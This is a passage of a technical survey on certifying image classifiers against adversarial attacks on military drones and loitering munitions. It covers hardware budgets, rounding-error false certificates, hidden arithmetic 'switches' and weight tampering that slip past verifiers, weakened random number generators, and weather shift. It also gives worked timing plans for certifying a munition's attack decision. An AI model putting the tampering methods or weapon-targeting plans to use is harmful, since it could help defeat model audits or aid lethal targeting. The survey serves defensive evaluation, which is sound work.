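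These results weaken the sceptics' argument about compute. The largest single-pass Lipschitz network certifies about 41% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, while a 32-by-32-pixel patch that turns black pixels white has an ℓ2 size of 55. The Lipschitz and patch certificates cover different attacks, but the patch certificate also needs about one pass, and it covers patches that an enemy could print and attach to a vehicle.

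### Newer methods

A drone could try to certify its own images by checking whether the model gives every masked version the same label as the unmasked one. This check doesn't require knowing the correct label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that it can't work on an image where a patch has already fooled the model, because the mask that hides the patch restores the label the model gave before the patch was added, so the labels can't all agree.

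MRCert, the method developed by Zhou and colleagues, uses up to four masks at a time and applies different tests to clean and patched images, so it can certify both. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate on 35.1% of the images on which the attack had succeeded, and on 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE certified none of them. However, MRCert certified only 39.5% of clean images against 32-pixel patches, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

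This partly answers the objection by Cullen and colleagues that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has attacked the image. If the enemy used at most one patch of the assumed size, MRCert's certificate shows that the drone's label is the one it would have given the clean image, though that label may still be wrong. The method also needs a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on a desktop graphics card for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 2.4 seconds each. An Orin NX would need very roughly 10 to 25 seconds per image, which might suit a reconnaissance drone but not most munitions.

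Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, propose a single round of masks, with each possible patch hidden behind several of them. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, where PatchCleanser reached 62.1%. There are two reasons for caution:

- The number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but there are many masks. By the paper's own formula, its main setting for a 2% patch needs 1,176, more than PatchCleanser's worst case of 666 passes.
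- The proofs show that enough masks hide the patch. They don't show that the voting rule then picks the right label. When the masks disagree, the rule looks for a class with exactly six votes, the number of masks that hide the patch. If an attacker let the right class win one extra vote, it would have seven, and the rule would return the most common label, which could be wrong.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, which are closer to a drone's view of a road with different vehicles on it. The number of masks again determines how much computation is needed.

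### Whether a camouflaged target fits the assumptions

Double masking works only if the classifier can still recognise the object with two masks over it. Saxena and colleagues found that this fails on traffic signs, because one mask can hide the number or symbol in the middle. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified 4.8% of signs. Training the network on images with the same masks raised that share to 60.0%.

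Against digital patches made to fool the undefended network, double masking lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6% with ordinary training but raised it from 80.7% to 85.7% with the new training. The new training alone therefore added about four points with no extra passes, and masking added another five but needed at least 36.

A vehicle seen from above could cause the same problem as a traffic sign. If a car takes up half the width of a 224 by 224 image, the roof sheet that Woo and Lee used is about 30 by 21 pixels, so it fits within the standard 32-pixel patch. But the car is then only about 112 by 45 pixels, and two 64-pixel masks can hide more than four-fifths of it. Cropping more tightly makes the car larger, but the patch and masks grow too, so two masks can still hide about two-thirds of it.

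The number of patches matters too. Woo and Lee also surrounded cars with three paper strips, each 3.2 metres long, which a single small square can't cover. Double masking can handle two patches with more masks, but this quickly becomes harder. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, neither PatchCURE nor a leading smoothing method could certify any image against two 48-by-48-pixel patches.

Most of these certificates also cover only the label of an image, while the aerial attacks are meant to stop the detector from finding the vehicle. Wang and colleagues write that certified defences for detectors are rare, and that the one designed for patches fails against multiple or large patches.

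Netting and full-body paint don't fit the assumptions. They cover the whole vehicle, so any mask large enough to hide the camouflage would also hide the target.

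## Does a certificate from the test site cover the model in the field?

A certificate from the test site against small changes or patches covers the drone only if the drone runs the exact function that the testers certified. That depends on which model engineers load, how they compress it and how the drone's processor rounds numbers.

### Three ways to deploy a smoothed model

After testers certify a smoothed classifier, a programme can load onto the field hardware the base classifier alone, the majority vote over noisy copies of the input without the certified radius, or the full certification procedure.

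The base classifier alone needs one pass per image, but the certificates don't apply to it. A certificate concerns the majority label among noisy copies of an image, so it could be true even if the base classifier mislabelled the exact image in the camera. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour image all lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 194 from the original, so their labels reveal almost nothing about how the base classifier labels the original or its closest neighbours. Cohen and colleagues prove one exception, that a two-class linear classifier is identical to its smoothed version, but useful image networks are not linear.

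If the drone runs the vote, the test results describe the classifier it uses in the field, because the vote almost always returns the smoothed classifier's label or abstains. Suppose testers certify 49% of images at radius 0.5. If the field images come from the same source as the test images, the smoothed classifier also labels about 49% of them correctly and keeps that label under any attack smaller than 0.5.

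For the image now in view, the full procedure also shows that any unattacked image within the certified radius would get the same label. This holds in any terrain or weather, because the proof does not depend on where the image came from.

### How much radius a small vote gives up

A drone that runs only the vote can't use the whole radius that the testers measured. If an image has a radius of R, an attack of size d can lower the top class's probability to

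Φ((R − d) / σ)

As the top class's probability approaches one half, a small vote ends in abstention more often. With only two classes, the top class needs 67 of 100 votes, and to get that many 95% of the time, it needs a probability of about 0.74. Since Φ⁻¹(0.74) is 0.64, the drone can rely on getting an answer only against attacks of size up to R − 0.64σ.

If the base classifier picks the right class on 95% of an image's noisy copies, with σ = 0.5, the image's certified radius is 0.5 × 1.64, or 0.82. An attack of size 0.5 can lower that share to 74%, and the 100-pass vote still returns an answer about 95% of the time. An attack of size 0.7, which is still inside the radius, can lower the share to about 60%, and the vote then returns an answer about 8% of the time.

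The table repeats the calculation for other vote sizes. The times are for ResNet-50 on an Orin NX with half its capacity free.

| Votes | Votes the leader needs | Probability needed to answer 95% of the time | Radius given up | Radius left in the example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 23 | 0.90 | 1.29σ | 0.18 | 33 ms |
| 100 | 67 | 0.74 | 0.64σ | 0.50 | 0.12 s |
| 1,000 | 553 | 0.58 | 0.20σ | 0.72 | 1.2 s |
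| 10,000 | 5,165 | 0.52 | 0.06σ | 0.79 | 12 s |

A drone that runs the vote on every video frame would therefore lose most of the certified radius in this example. Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 1,000 would recover more than two-thirds of that loss, if the mission allows a second for the decision.

Testers can allow for the loss by subtracting it from every radius they report. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using a version of their theorem that certifies the radius within which the top class keeps a set lead. Their result of 49% at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25, becomes 49% at radius 0.34 for a drone that runs 100 votes. This figure is cautious because the formula assumes the worst possible base classifier, and real ones usually lose votes more slowly under attack.

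Single-pass methods avoid this gap. The testers and the drone run the same Lipschitz-bounded network once per image and take the label directly from its scores. No vote is needed, so the whole radius is usable. The same is true of an ordinary network that a formal verifier has checked. But the drone runs exactly the function that was tested only if nobody changes the network after testing and both computers do the arithmetic the same way.

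### Compressed and retrained networks

Engineers usually quantize the network or prune it by removing the weights that matter least. Either change produces a different base classifier, so the old certificates no longer apply.

Certifying the compressed network from scratch solves the problem but repeats all the work. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the first round of certification instead:

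1. Certify the original network as usual. For each image, store the top class, the lower bound L on its probability, the label of every noisy copy and the seeds, which are the starting numbers that let a computer generate the same noise again.
2. Recreate some of the noisy copies, run the compressed network on them and count how often its label differs from the stored one.
3. Use that count to compute an upper bound, ζ, on the probability that the two networks disagree.
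4. Certify the compressed network at radius σ × Φ⁻¹(L − ζ), provided L − ζ is above one half.

The method saves passes because a probability near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near 50%. Estimating a probability to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 217,000 samples if the true value is 50%, but about 41,500 if it is 5%. With σ = 1, the average probability of disagreement, ζ, for 8-bit networks was lower still, at 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet.

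Subtracting ζ reduces the radius slightly for most images but much more for the most robust ones. With ζ = 0.6%, the radius falls from 1.64σ to 1.59σ for an image with L = 0.95, and from 3.09σ to 2.46σ for one with L = 0.999. The method therefore takes a new vote when L is very close to 1, instead of subtracting ζ. The two steps also have error rates of 0.1% each, which add up to 0.2%.

Ugare and colleagues timed the method on 500 images from each dataset and compared it with fresh certification that reached the same average radius. For an 8-bit ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the time fell from 2.9 hours to 0.7, a speed-up of 4.1 times. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the speed-up was only 1.24 times (from 27.8 hours to 22.5), or 1.33 times for a larger average radius (from 53.9 hours to 40.6). With 20% of the weights pruned, the networks' predictions differed more often, and on ImageNet the method was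 slower than fresh certification at two of the three noise levels and no faster at the third.

A programme that has settled on one 8-bit network gains little from this method, since it can certify that network directly. The method is more useful to engineers comparing many compressed versions. They also have to test the version that the drone's own software produces. Ugare and colleagues ran their 8-bit networks on a server's main processor, and a drone's accelerator may convert the same weights differently.

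Retraining can change the certificates far more than compression does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. But at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, a leading formal verifier certified an average of 54% of the test images, with a standard deviation of 29 points between networks. The researchers had not trained the networks to be certifiable, which probably widened the spread. Still, a programme can't infer from equal accuracy that a monthly update is as robust as the last version.

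### False certificates from rounding

Most certificates rest on proofs about exact numbers, but computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round the result of every operation. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that this can make a smoothing certificate false. Their example has a single pixel and a base classifier that does the following:

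- subtract 210/255 from the input, then add it back;
- return class 1 if the result is exactly the original input, and class 0 otherwise.

In exact arithmetic, the answer is always class 1. In floating-point arithmetic, numbers made by adding noise to 210/255 come through this round trip unchanged, so the vote is practically unanimous, while those made by adding noise to 0 come through unchanged only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, smoothing certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but it assigns class 0 to a pixel value of 0, which is inside that radius at a distance of about 0.8. The smoothing proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap, but here rounding leaves a trace of the original that the classifier can detect.

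The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier that smoothing certifies at radius 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although every one has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside a normal one and pass a test if it knew the images in advance. A defence ministry that buys models from contractors should therefore keep its test images secret.

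Voráček and Hein also developed a sound version of smoothing, which takes essentially no extra time on 8-bit images. They found no substantial difference between its certificates and the usual ones on ordinary classifiers, so these classifiers seem to be safe.

Lipschitz certificates are more exposed to rounding errors than smoothing certificates are, because they depend on the network's exact scores, whereas smoothing works with any base classifier, including one that rounds. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and neural networks. Tobler and colleagues found that an unverified certifier could round the Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights down to zero, which would imply an unlimited radius.

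The certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote avoids this error, but it still assumes that the drone runs the network in exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates for networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. An attack on the 32-bit networks at the standard radii of 0.14 to 0.3 found none. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates occurred at radii up to 0.009, still far below the standard range.

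Someone who can tamper with the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every value in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and made the next layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel out, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers loses small differences between scores. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On a similar CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

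Murray's remedy is to compute the largest possible rounding error and require the gap between scores to exceed that too. The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. It lowered certified accuracy from 95.4% to 95.2% on digits and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. This is an obstacle for small drones because their chips are fastest at low precision.

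Integer arithmetic may avoid this problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, suggest fixed-point numbers, which computers can store as integers, because their rounding error has a known limit. Adding integers also gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space set aside for it. Floating-point sums can depend on the order, which can change with the processor, the software and the number of images in a batch.

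Szász and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit these differences. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but in 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. A neuron that computes this sum can therefore act as a hidden switch that depends on the arithmetic used. One network with such a switch labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. A second network was 98.11% accurate on a graphics card that processed ten images at a time, but 0.11% accurate when the card processed them one at a time, as a drone with a single-pass model would. Every formal verifier they tested detected the switch in the second network but missed the one in the first.

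Testers can catch switches like these by running their labelled images on the drone's own board, with its in-flight settings, and comparing the accuracy. This check takes one pass per image. It would not reveal Murray's tampering, which leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

### Weak random numbers

Smoothing also relies on the noise matching what the formula assumes. Computers usually produce this noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a seed into a sequence of numbers that only look random. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the default generator in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library. Changing just one bit in every 64 made smoothing misstate an image's robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed NIST's recommended randomness tests.

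To draw one value from the normal distribution, the program uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit to choose the sign, and the rest to choose a position within the slice. An attacker can therefore skew the noise or change how often large values occur by interfering with a single bit.

An attacker who alters the random number generator at the test site can make a weak model look robust. If the noise is altered on the drone, the drone is no longer running the classifier that the testers certified. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so if a drone used the same seed every time it was switched on, an enemy who captured one could work out its noise in advance, just as with stored noise patterns. Single-pass networks don't have this weakness because they don't use random numbers in flight.

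### New terrain and weather

Suppose that none of this goes wrong and testers certify 500 of 1,000 images at the required radius. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 46.9% to 53.1%. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses a more cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts

√(ln(2/ψ) / 2m)

from the observed share, where m is the number of test examples and ψ is the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 images and ψ = 0.05, this is 4.3 percentage points, so the true share is at least 45.7%.

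Both calculations assume that the images are independent. If the 1,000 images instead came from 20 flights, with 50 from each, and results within a flight had a correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 170 independent images. The interval would widen from about 3 percentage points either side to 7.5.

An interval covers only the conditions represented in the sample. The same restriction applies to RRISE's calibration and to *ShiftGuard* (2026), which limits an image classifier's error rate by letting it reject doubtful images. *ShiftGuard* notes that accuracy can change even on a new test set nominally from the same source, and that its experiments cannot verify the assumption that the sample represents the conditions of use.

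Weather can sharply reduce certified radii. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) certified smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero, fell by up to 56%. The classifiers performed well on fine-grained damage such as pixelation, which resembles the noise in their training. They did much worse with fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, which alter large areas of an image smoothly. Networks trained for robustness without certificates stayed accurate on these images, so the images could still be classified. Training on a wider variety of altered images raised the average radius on damaged images by 18% compared with other training methods.

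Military recognition systems have had similar trouble with plain accuracy. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, does so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Defense One describes an experimental target recogniser that did well in perfect conditions and failed after a subtle change. Military Times puts the recogniser's accuracy in real conditions at about 25%, although its own confidence rating was 90%.

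None of these systems had certificates, but certified accuracy can't be higher than plain accuracy. If a model recognises 30% of tanks in snow, its certified accuracy on those tanks is at most 30% at any radius, whatever the testers measured in summer.

Choosing the most robust of several trained networks may not help either. Le and Cao also trained ten networks to detect frost in pictures of Mars and compared the share of images certified for each network on two halves of the test set. At one of the radii tested, the correlation between the halves was 0.31, while for handwritten digits it was at least 0.97. Each half had only 50 images, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

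Some researchers try to extend the guarantee to new conditions. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds a model's error on new data if the new images differ from the old ones by no more than a known amount and the correct label for any given image stays the same. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) includes a guarantee that holds for colour shifts of any size. For each vote, the method picks one of the three colour channels at random, rescales its brightness and blanks out the other two, so changing the strength of a colour has no effect. The best model had a certified accuracy of 87.1% against these shifts. But nobody has a comparable description of snow, smoke or an unfamiliar landscape, or can put a limit in advance on how much an enemy will change a scene.

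If a drone computes certificates on board, its crew can treat a sudden drop in the share of certified frames as a warning that conditions no longer match those in the test. A reconnaissance drone that can't compute certificates can send its first images of the new terrain back to the test site. Once people have labelled 1,000 of them, testers can measure certified accuracy in the new conditions with less than $100 of rented computing.

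## Which certified models fit which hardware

A drone can compute certificates over new terrain only if its computer finishes them in time. Whether it can depends on the method and the computer, although Savva and colleagues consider robustness methods in general too demanding for small devices in the field.

### Time per pass on two small boards

Lin and colleagues ran the full 100,000 passes on small boards, so dividing their times by 100,000 gives the time for one pass. The images were 32 by 32 pixels. The figures in the table apply only if the board does nothing else.

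| Board and network | One pass | 100 votes | 1,000 passes | Passes in one video frame (33 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 0.33 ms | 33 ms | 0.33 s | 100 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 0.92 ms | 92 ms | 0.92 s | 36 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 2.4 ms | 240 ms | 2.4 s | 13 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 6.9 ms | 690 ms | 6.9 s | 4 |

On the Orin Nano, the 100-pass vote with the smaller network takes almost a full video frame, which leaves no time to detect or track anything. On the Raspberry Pi, the vote takes at least seven frames.

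Better software would shorten these times. Lin and colleagues ran the networks in PyTorch, the standard research toolkit, without converting them for the chip. A threefold speedup would be enough to fit ResNet-110's 100 votes into one frame.

### The methods compared

The next table uses benchmark speeds for ResNet-50 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, except where it names another network. The calculations assume that half of each processor is free for the task. The Skynode S figures are estimates, the Orin NX runs in its efficiency setting, and the AGX Orin runs at full speed. The certification rows include 100 passes to guess the class. The last column gives the distance that a munition with an Orin NX would fly at 185 km/h while it waits for the result.

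| Method | Passes | Skynode S | Orin NX | AGX Orin | Energy, Orin NX | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full certification | 100,100 | 28 min | 2 min | 31 s | 890 J | 6.1 km |
| Short certification | 1,100 | 18 s | 1.3 s | 0.34 s | 10 J | 67 m |
| 100-vote prediction | 100 | 1.7 s | 0.12 s | 31 ms | 0.9 J | 6 m |
| Surrogate (RRISE) | 1 | 17 ms | up to 5 ms | 1.3 ms | under 0.04 J | under 1 m |
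| Small LipNeXt, 32 by 32 images | 1 | 70 ms | up to 20 ms | up to 5 ms | under 0.2 J | up to 1 m |
| Largest LipNeXt, full-size images | 1 | does not fit | 0.12 s | 31 ms | 0.9 J | 6 m |
| PatchCleanser masking | 36–666 | 0.6–11 s | 0.04–0.8 s | 0.01–0.2 s | 0.3–6 J | 2–41 m |
| PatchCURE masking | about 1 | 0.13 s | under 20 ms | under 20 ms | under 0.2 J | up to 1 m |

Full certification is too slow for any weapon on its final approach. But a reconnaissance drone watching a parked vehicle could spend two minutes certifying one stored image, and a vehicle with an AGX Orin could certify one in half a minute. Savva and colleagues are therefore right about full certification on weapons, but not on every field device.

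Short certification is practical for a single decision on an Orin NX or better. A munition that locks on at one kilometre would still have more than 900 metres left to fly when the result arrived. On a Skynode S, the same certification takes 18 seconds. An attack drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 510 metres in that time, so it would have time for only one attempt from the same distance.

Only one-pass methods are fast enough to certify every video frame. RRISE's surrogate fits on all the hardware, but its guarantee fails under attack. The small LipNeXt gives a real certificate on small crops and keeps up with video on both Orin modules. PatchCURE also keeps up and defends against printed patches, but it can't certify a frame without knowing its correct label. The AGX Orin can just finish a 100-vote prediction within the time of one frame, but that prediction doesn't include a certified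 radius.

The time a model takes for one pass depends heavily on the type of layer it uses. In tests by Pauli and colleagues, LipKernel layers took from under a millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, while two alternatives that use Fourier transforms took from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds. Pauli and colleagues describe this as the difference between a control system that updates 100 times a second and one that updates every 10 seconds.

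The LipNeXt figures are the least certain in the table because they come from counting operations, which can mispredict speed and energy use. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (2026) compared two networks on an Orin Nano, and the one with fewer operations was slower and used twice the energy, at 72 millijoules per pass. At that rate, a short certification would use about 80 joules instead of 10. A loitering munition uses that much energy in about a fifth of a second of flight, so time is still a tighter limit than energy.

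Compression can make a method fit on hardware that couldn't otherwise run it. Adversarial purification uses a diffusion model to clean an image before classification. Savva and colleagues cut the model's size by more than 85% and ran it up to 60 times faster, including on a Jetson Xavier NX. Accuracy under strong attacks rose from 55.7% to 74.3%. Purification gives no certificate, but a similar reduction might help denoised smoothing, which has to run its denoiser on every noisy copy of the input.

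### How batching helps, and where it stops

A vote over a batch of noisy copies is faster than running the network on each copy separately, because the processor reads the network's weights once for the whole batch and keeps more of its arithmetic circuits busy. ResNet-50 has about 26 megabytes of weights in 8-bit form, and the AGX Orin needs at least 0.13 milliseconds to read them.

In NVIDIA's results for the AGX Orin, the time per image falls from 0.64 milliseconds for a single image to 0.27 in batches of eight and 0.16 in large batches.

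Weaker chips gain less from batching because a single image already uses much of their capacity. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small YOLO detector processed 210 images a second on an Orin Nano, rising to 320 with batches of 16. On the older Jetson Nano, batches of eight raised the speed only from 20 to 22. The table therefore assumes no batching penalty for one-pass methods on the Skynode S but up to a fourfold penalty on the Orin NX.

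Very large networks can gain more from batching. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) gives times for π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. On a Jetson Orin, a single run took 310 milliseconds and a batch of 20 took 677, only 2.2 times as long. But the extra outputs were alternative movement plans. Batching might help less with noisy images, which have to go through the whole network.

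Once the arithmetic circuits are fully occupied, a larger batch uses more memory without increasing throughput. On the Orin Nano, ResNet-50 kept the graphics processor busy over 98% of the time while using less than 3% of the graphics memory, so memory does not limit a vote on small crops. It does limit a vote on large images. Even on a data-centre card, Massena and colleagues could only partly batch their noisy street scenes, which have 21 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 crop. If the intermediate results grow in proportion to the pixel count, 100 copies would need 2 to 4 gigabytes, half or more of the memory on a small board.

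The assumption that half the processor is free is also optimistic if each task runs as a separate program. Chakraborty and colleagues found that ResNet-50 took 1 to 2 milliseconds per batch on the Orin Nano with one or two programs running. With four programs it took about 30 times as long, and with eight about 70 times, because the programs kept interrupting each other on the main processor. Enlarging the batch within one program caused almost no such slowdown. A designer should therefore run the whole vote as one program with large batches.

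Running out of memory can be worse than a slow answer. On Jetson boards, the main and graphics processors share memory, and running four copies of a segmentation network used up the memory on the older Jetson Nano and made it reboot. A reboot during a munition's final approach would probably end the mission.

### Chips built for repeated noisy passes

Several groups have implemented a similar computation, Monte Carlo dropout, on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times on the same input, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

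*When Monte-Carlo Dropout Meets Multi-Exit* (2023) reports 33 times the energy efficiency of a graphics card and 65 times that of an ordinary processor on handwritten digits. *Optimizing Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks on an FPGA-based Accelerator* (2021) reports up to 10 times the speed of a graphics card on heart signals, with nearly 106 times the energy efficiency. *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports a smaller gain over rival accelerators, with up to four times their energy efficiency.

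Smoothing would probably gain less than these figures suggest. The networks used for digits and heart signals are small and leave most of a graphics card idle, so the comparison favours the FPGA. A dropout design that switches off neurons only in the later layers can run the early layers once, but smoothing adds noise to the image, so each pass must run the whole network. For a munition, the tenfold gain in speed would matter far more than the hundredfold gain in energy efficiency.

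Analog in-memory chips look like an even closer match. They store a network's weights as electrical properties of memory cells and do the multiplication there, so the weights don't have to be moved. Their circuits are inherently noisy. *Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018) modelled this noise as Gaussian and took votes over several noisy runs, which recovered accuracy when the noise was strong. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), a real analog chip resisted attacks better than a digital accelerator, even when the attacks were designed on the chip itself.

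The noise in such a chip can't replace the noise added for smoothing, because the smoothing proof needs Gaussian noise of known strength on the pixels. The chip's noise arises in the weights and circuits, and part of it depends on the values involved. Another part is fixed when engineers write the weights to the chip, so it is the same in every run and adds no new information to a vote across runs.

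A designer could still add digital noise to each image and use the analog chip as the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows a random base classifier, so the proof would hold as long as the chip behaved consistently during the vote. But the weights differ slightly from chip to chip and drift over time, so a certificate from a test on one chip would not cover another chip, or the same chip after a year in storage.

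### Hard images and deadlines

A vote of fixed length takes about the same time on every image. Adaptive sampling needs fewer passes on easy images but takes an unpredictable time on hard ones. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on a data-centre processor, Voráček's betting method cut the average time per image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 seconds to 24.9 on ImageNet. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a speed-up of more than three times, but Lin and colleagues measured a much smaller one for the same method, from 9.8 seconds to 6.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 seconds to 109.9 on ImageNet.

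A real-time system must allow for its longest run, even if the average run is short, and an enemy can force that longest run. Suppose the drone checks for a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, so the top class needs a probability above 84.1%. An image whose top class has a probability of 95% would normally pass quickly. In the worst case, an attack of size 0.32 lowers that probability to almost exactly 84.1%, and the check then takes extremely long. Even at one percentage point above the threshold, the betting method needs about 32,000 votes, which take 38 seconds on an Orin NX with half its capacity free.

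The practical solution is to set a deadline after which the drone treats the image as uncertified. With one second for the count, the Orin NX can take about 840 votes. A test of that fixed length certifies a radius of 0.5 if about 740 votes agree. An image whose true radius is 0.64 or more would pass at least 95% of the time. Images with a true radius between 0.5 and 0.64 are robust enough but would often fail.

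The betting method's bound holds at every number of votes, so the deadline can be a time limit instead of a fixed number of passes. This is useful when heat slows the processor.

### What a guaranteed running time requires

Even a fixed number of passes has no guaranteed running time on a modern processor. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* explains that the time for one instruction depends on what the processor did before it, and that programs on different cores delay each other when they share memory. A long vote averages out some random delays, but not a drop in clock speed that slows every batch.

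Exact bounds on running time are possible on simpler hardware. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) turns a trained network into plain C code and runs it on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing. Standard analysis tools can then calculate the longest possible run. The test network steered a vehicle around a race track. For smoothing, engineers could multiply the bound for one pass by the number of passes, but a processor this simple would be far too slow for hundreds of passes through ResNet-50.

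*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2021), a study by the EU's civil aviation safety agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, makes it a fundamental requirement that a network keep its guaranteed performance when engineers move it from the development computer to the aircraft's. A later addition to the study analyses whether graphics processors can comply with two existing sets of guidance, AMC 20-152A for airborne hardware and AMC 20-193 for multi-core processors. It identifies challenges with both, so a high average speed would not be enough for a Jetson module to pass.

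In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects most of the training evidence to carry over when a developer moves an approved model to a new onboard computer, but it applies all eleven of its main implementation objectives again. A drone maker that followed this guidance would have to meet those objectives again when it replaced an Orin NX with a Skynode S.

The same paper discusses surrogate models mainly as substitutes for physics simulations. It says developers should record how accurate the original model is, then identify and reduce the uncertainty that the surrogate adds. RRISE's calibration attempts the second step, but not for images that an enemy chooses.

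The international standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for the joint guidelines. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with guidance on use cases to follow in June 2027. These civil documents set no timing limit for a munition, but a military programme could reasonably model its own rules on them.

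### Certifying only the final decision

Even an Orin NX can't run a short certification on every frame, so the obvious compromise is to certify only the image a weapon uses to decide whether to attack, while a tracker follows the object.

Suppose a munition locks on at one kilometre, flies at 185 km/h and has to commit by 300 metres. That leaves 13.6 seconds, enough for about 11,000 passes on half an Orin NX. Splitting them into ten short certifications spread over the approach would be more useful than using them all on one image, because it would cover ten views of the target, the last taken about 67 metres before the decision. The munition should act only if most or all of the certifications succeed. If one success were enough, the chance of acting on a false certificate could rise from 0.1% to 1%.

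The certificate covers only changes made after the software has cut out the crop. An attack on the full frame could move the detector's box by a few pixels. Every edge in the crop would then shift, and the new crop could lie far outside the certified radius of the old one. To guard against such attacks, designers would need a guarantee for the detector as well, or a box that doesn't depend on the image, such as one an operator has drawn.

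### Spreading the passes over several frames

A drone can also spread the computation for one certification over many frames. Half of an Orin NX's computing capacity can run 28 passes per frame, so 1,100 passes take about 40 frames. The proof still holds if all the noisy copies come from one stored image, but the result arrives 1.3 seconds after that image was captured.

However, the certificate doesn't carry over to the newest frame. Camera noise or a slight movement can change the values in a 224 by 224 colour image by a typical amount of one brightness step. That puts the two images 1.5 apart in ℓ2, three times the certificate's radius of 0.5.

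Adding noise to each new frame and pooling the votes breaks the certificate's assumption that every vote comes from noise around the same image. Suppose a class has a probability of 99% on nine frames and 30% on the tenth. The pooled probability is 92%, and with σ = 0.5 the formula gives a radius of 0.71. But the class doesn't have a majority on the tenth frame, which may be the latest one.

Pooled votes can support a weaker guarantee about the whole clip, whose label is the class with the highest average probability across its frames. If an attacker changes each frame by less than 0.71, that average stays above one half, because under the worst-case formula it falls no faster than it would for a single image with a probability of 92%. The clip's label then can't change, although the labels of individual frames may. The tracker must also have followed the same object throughout, which the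 certificate can't establish.

### Sending the image to the ground

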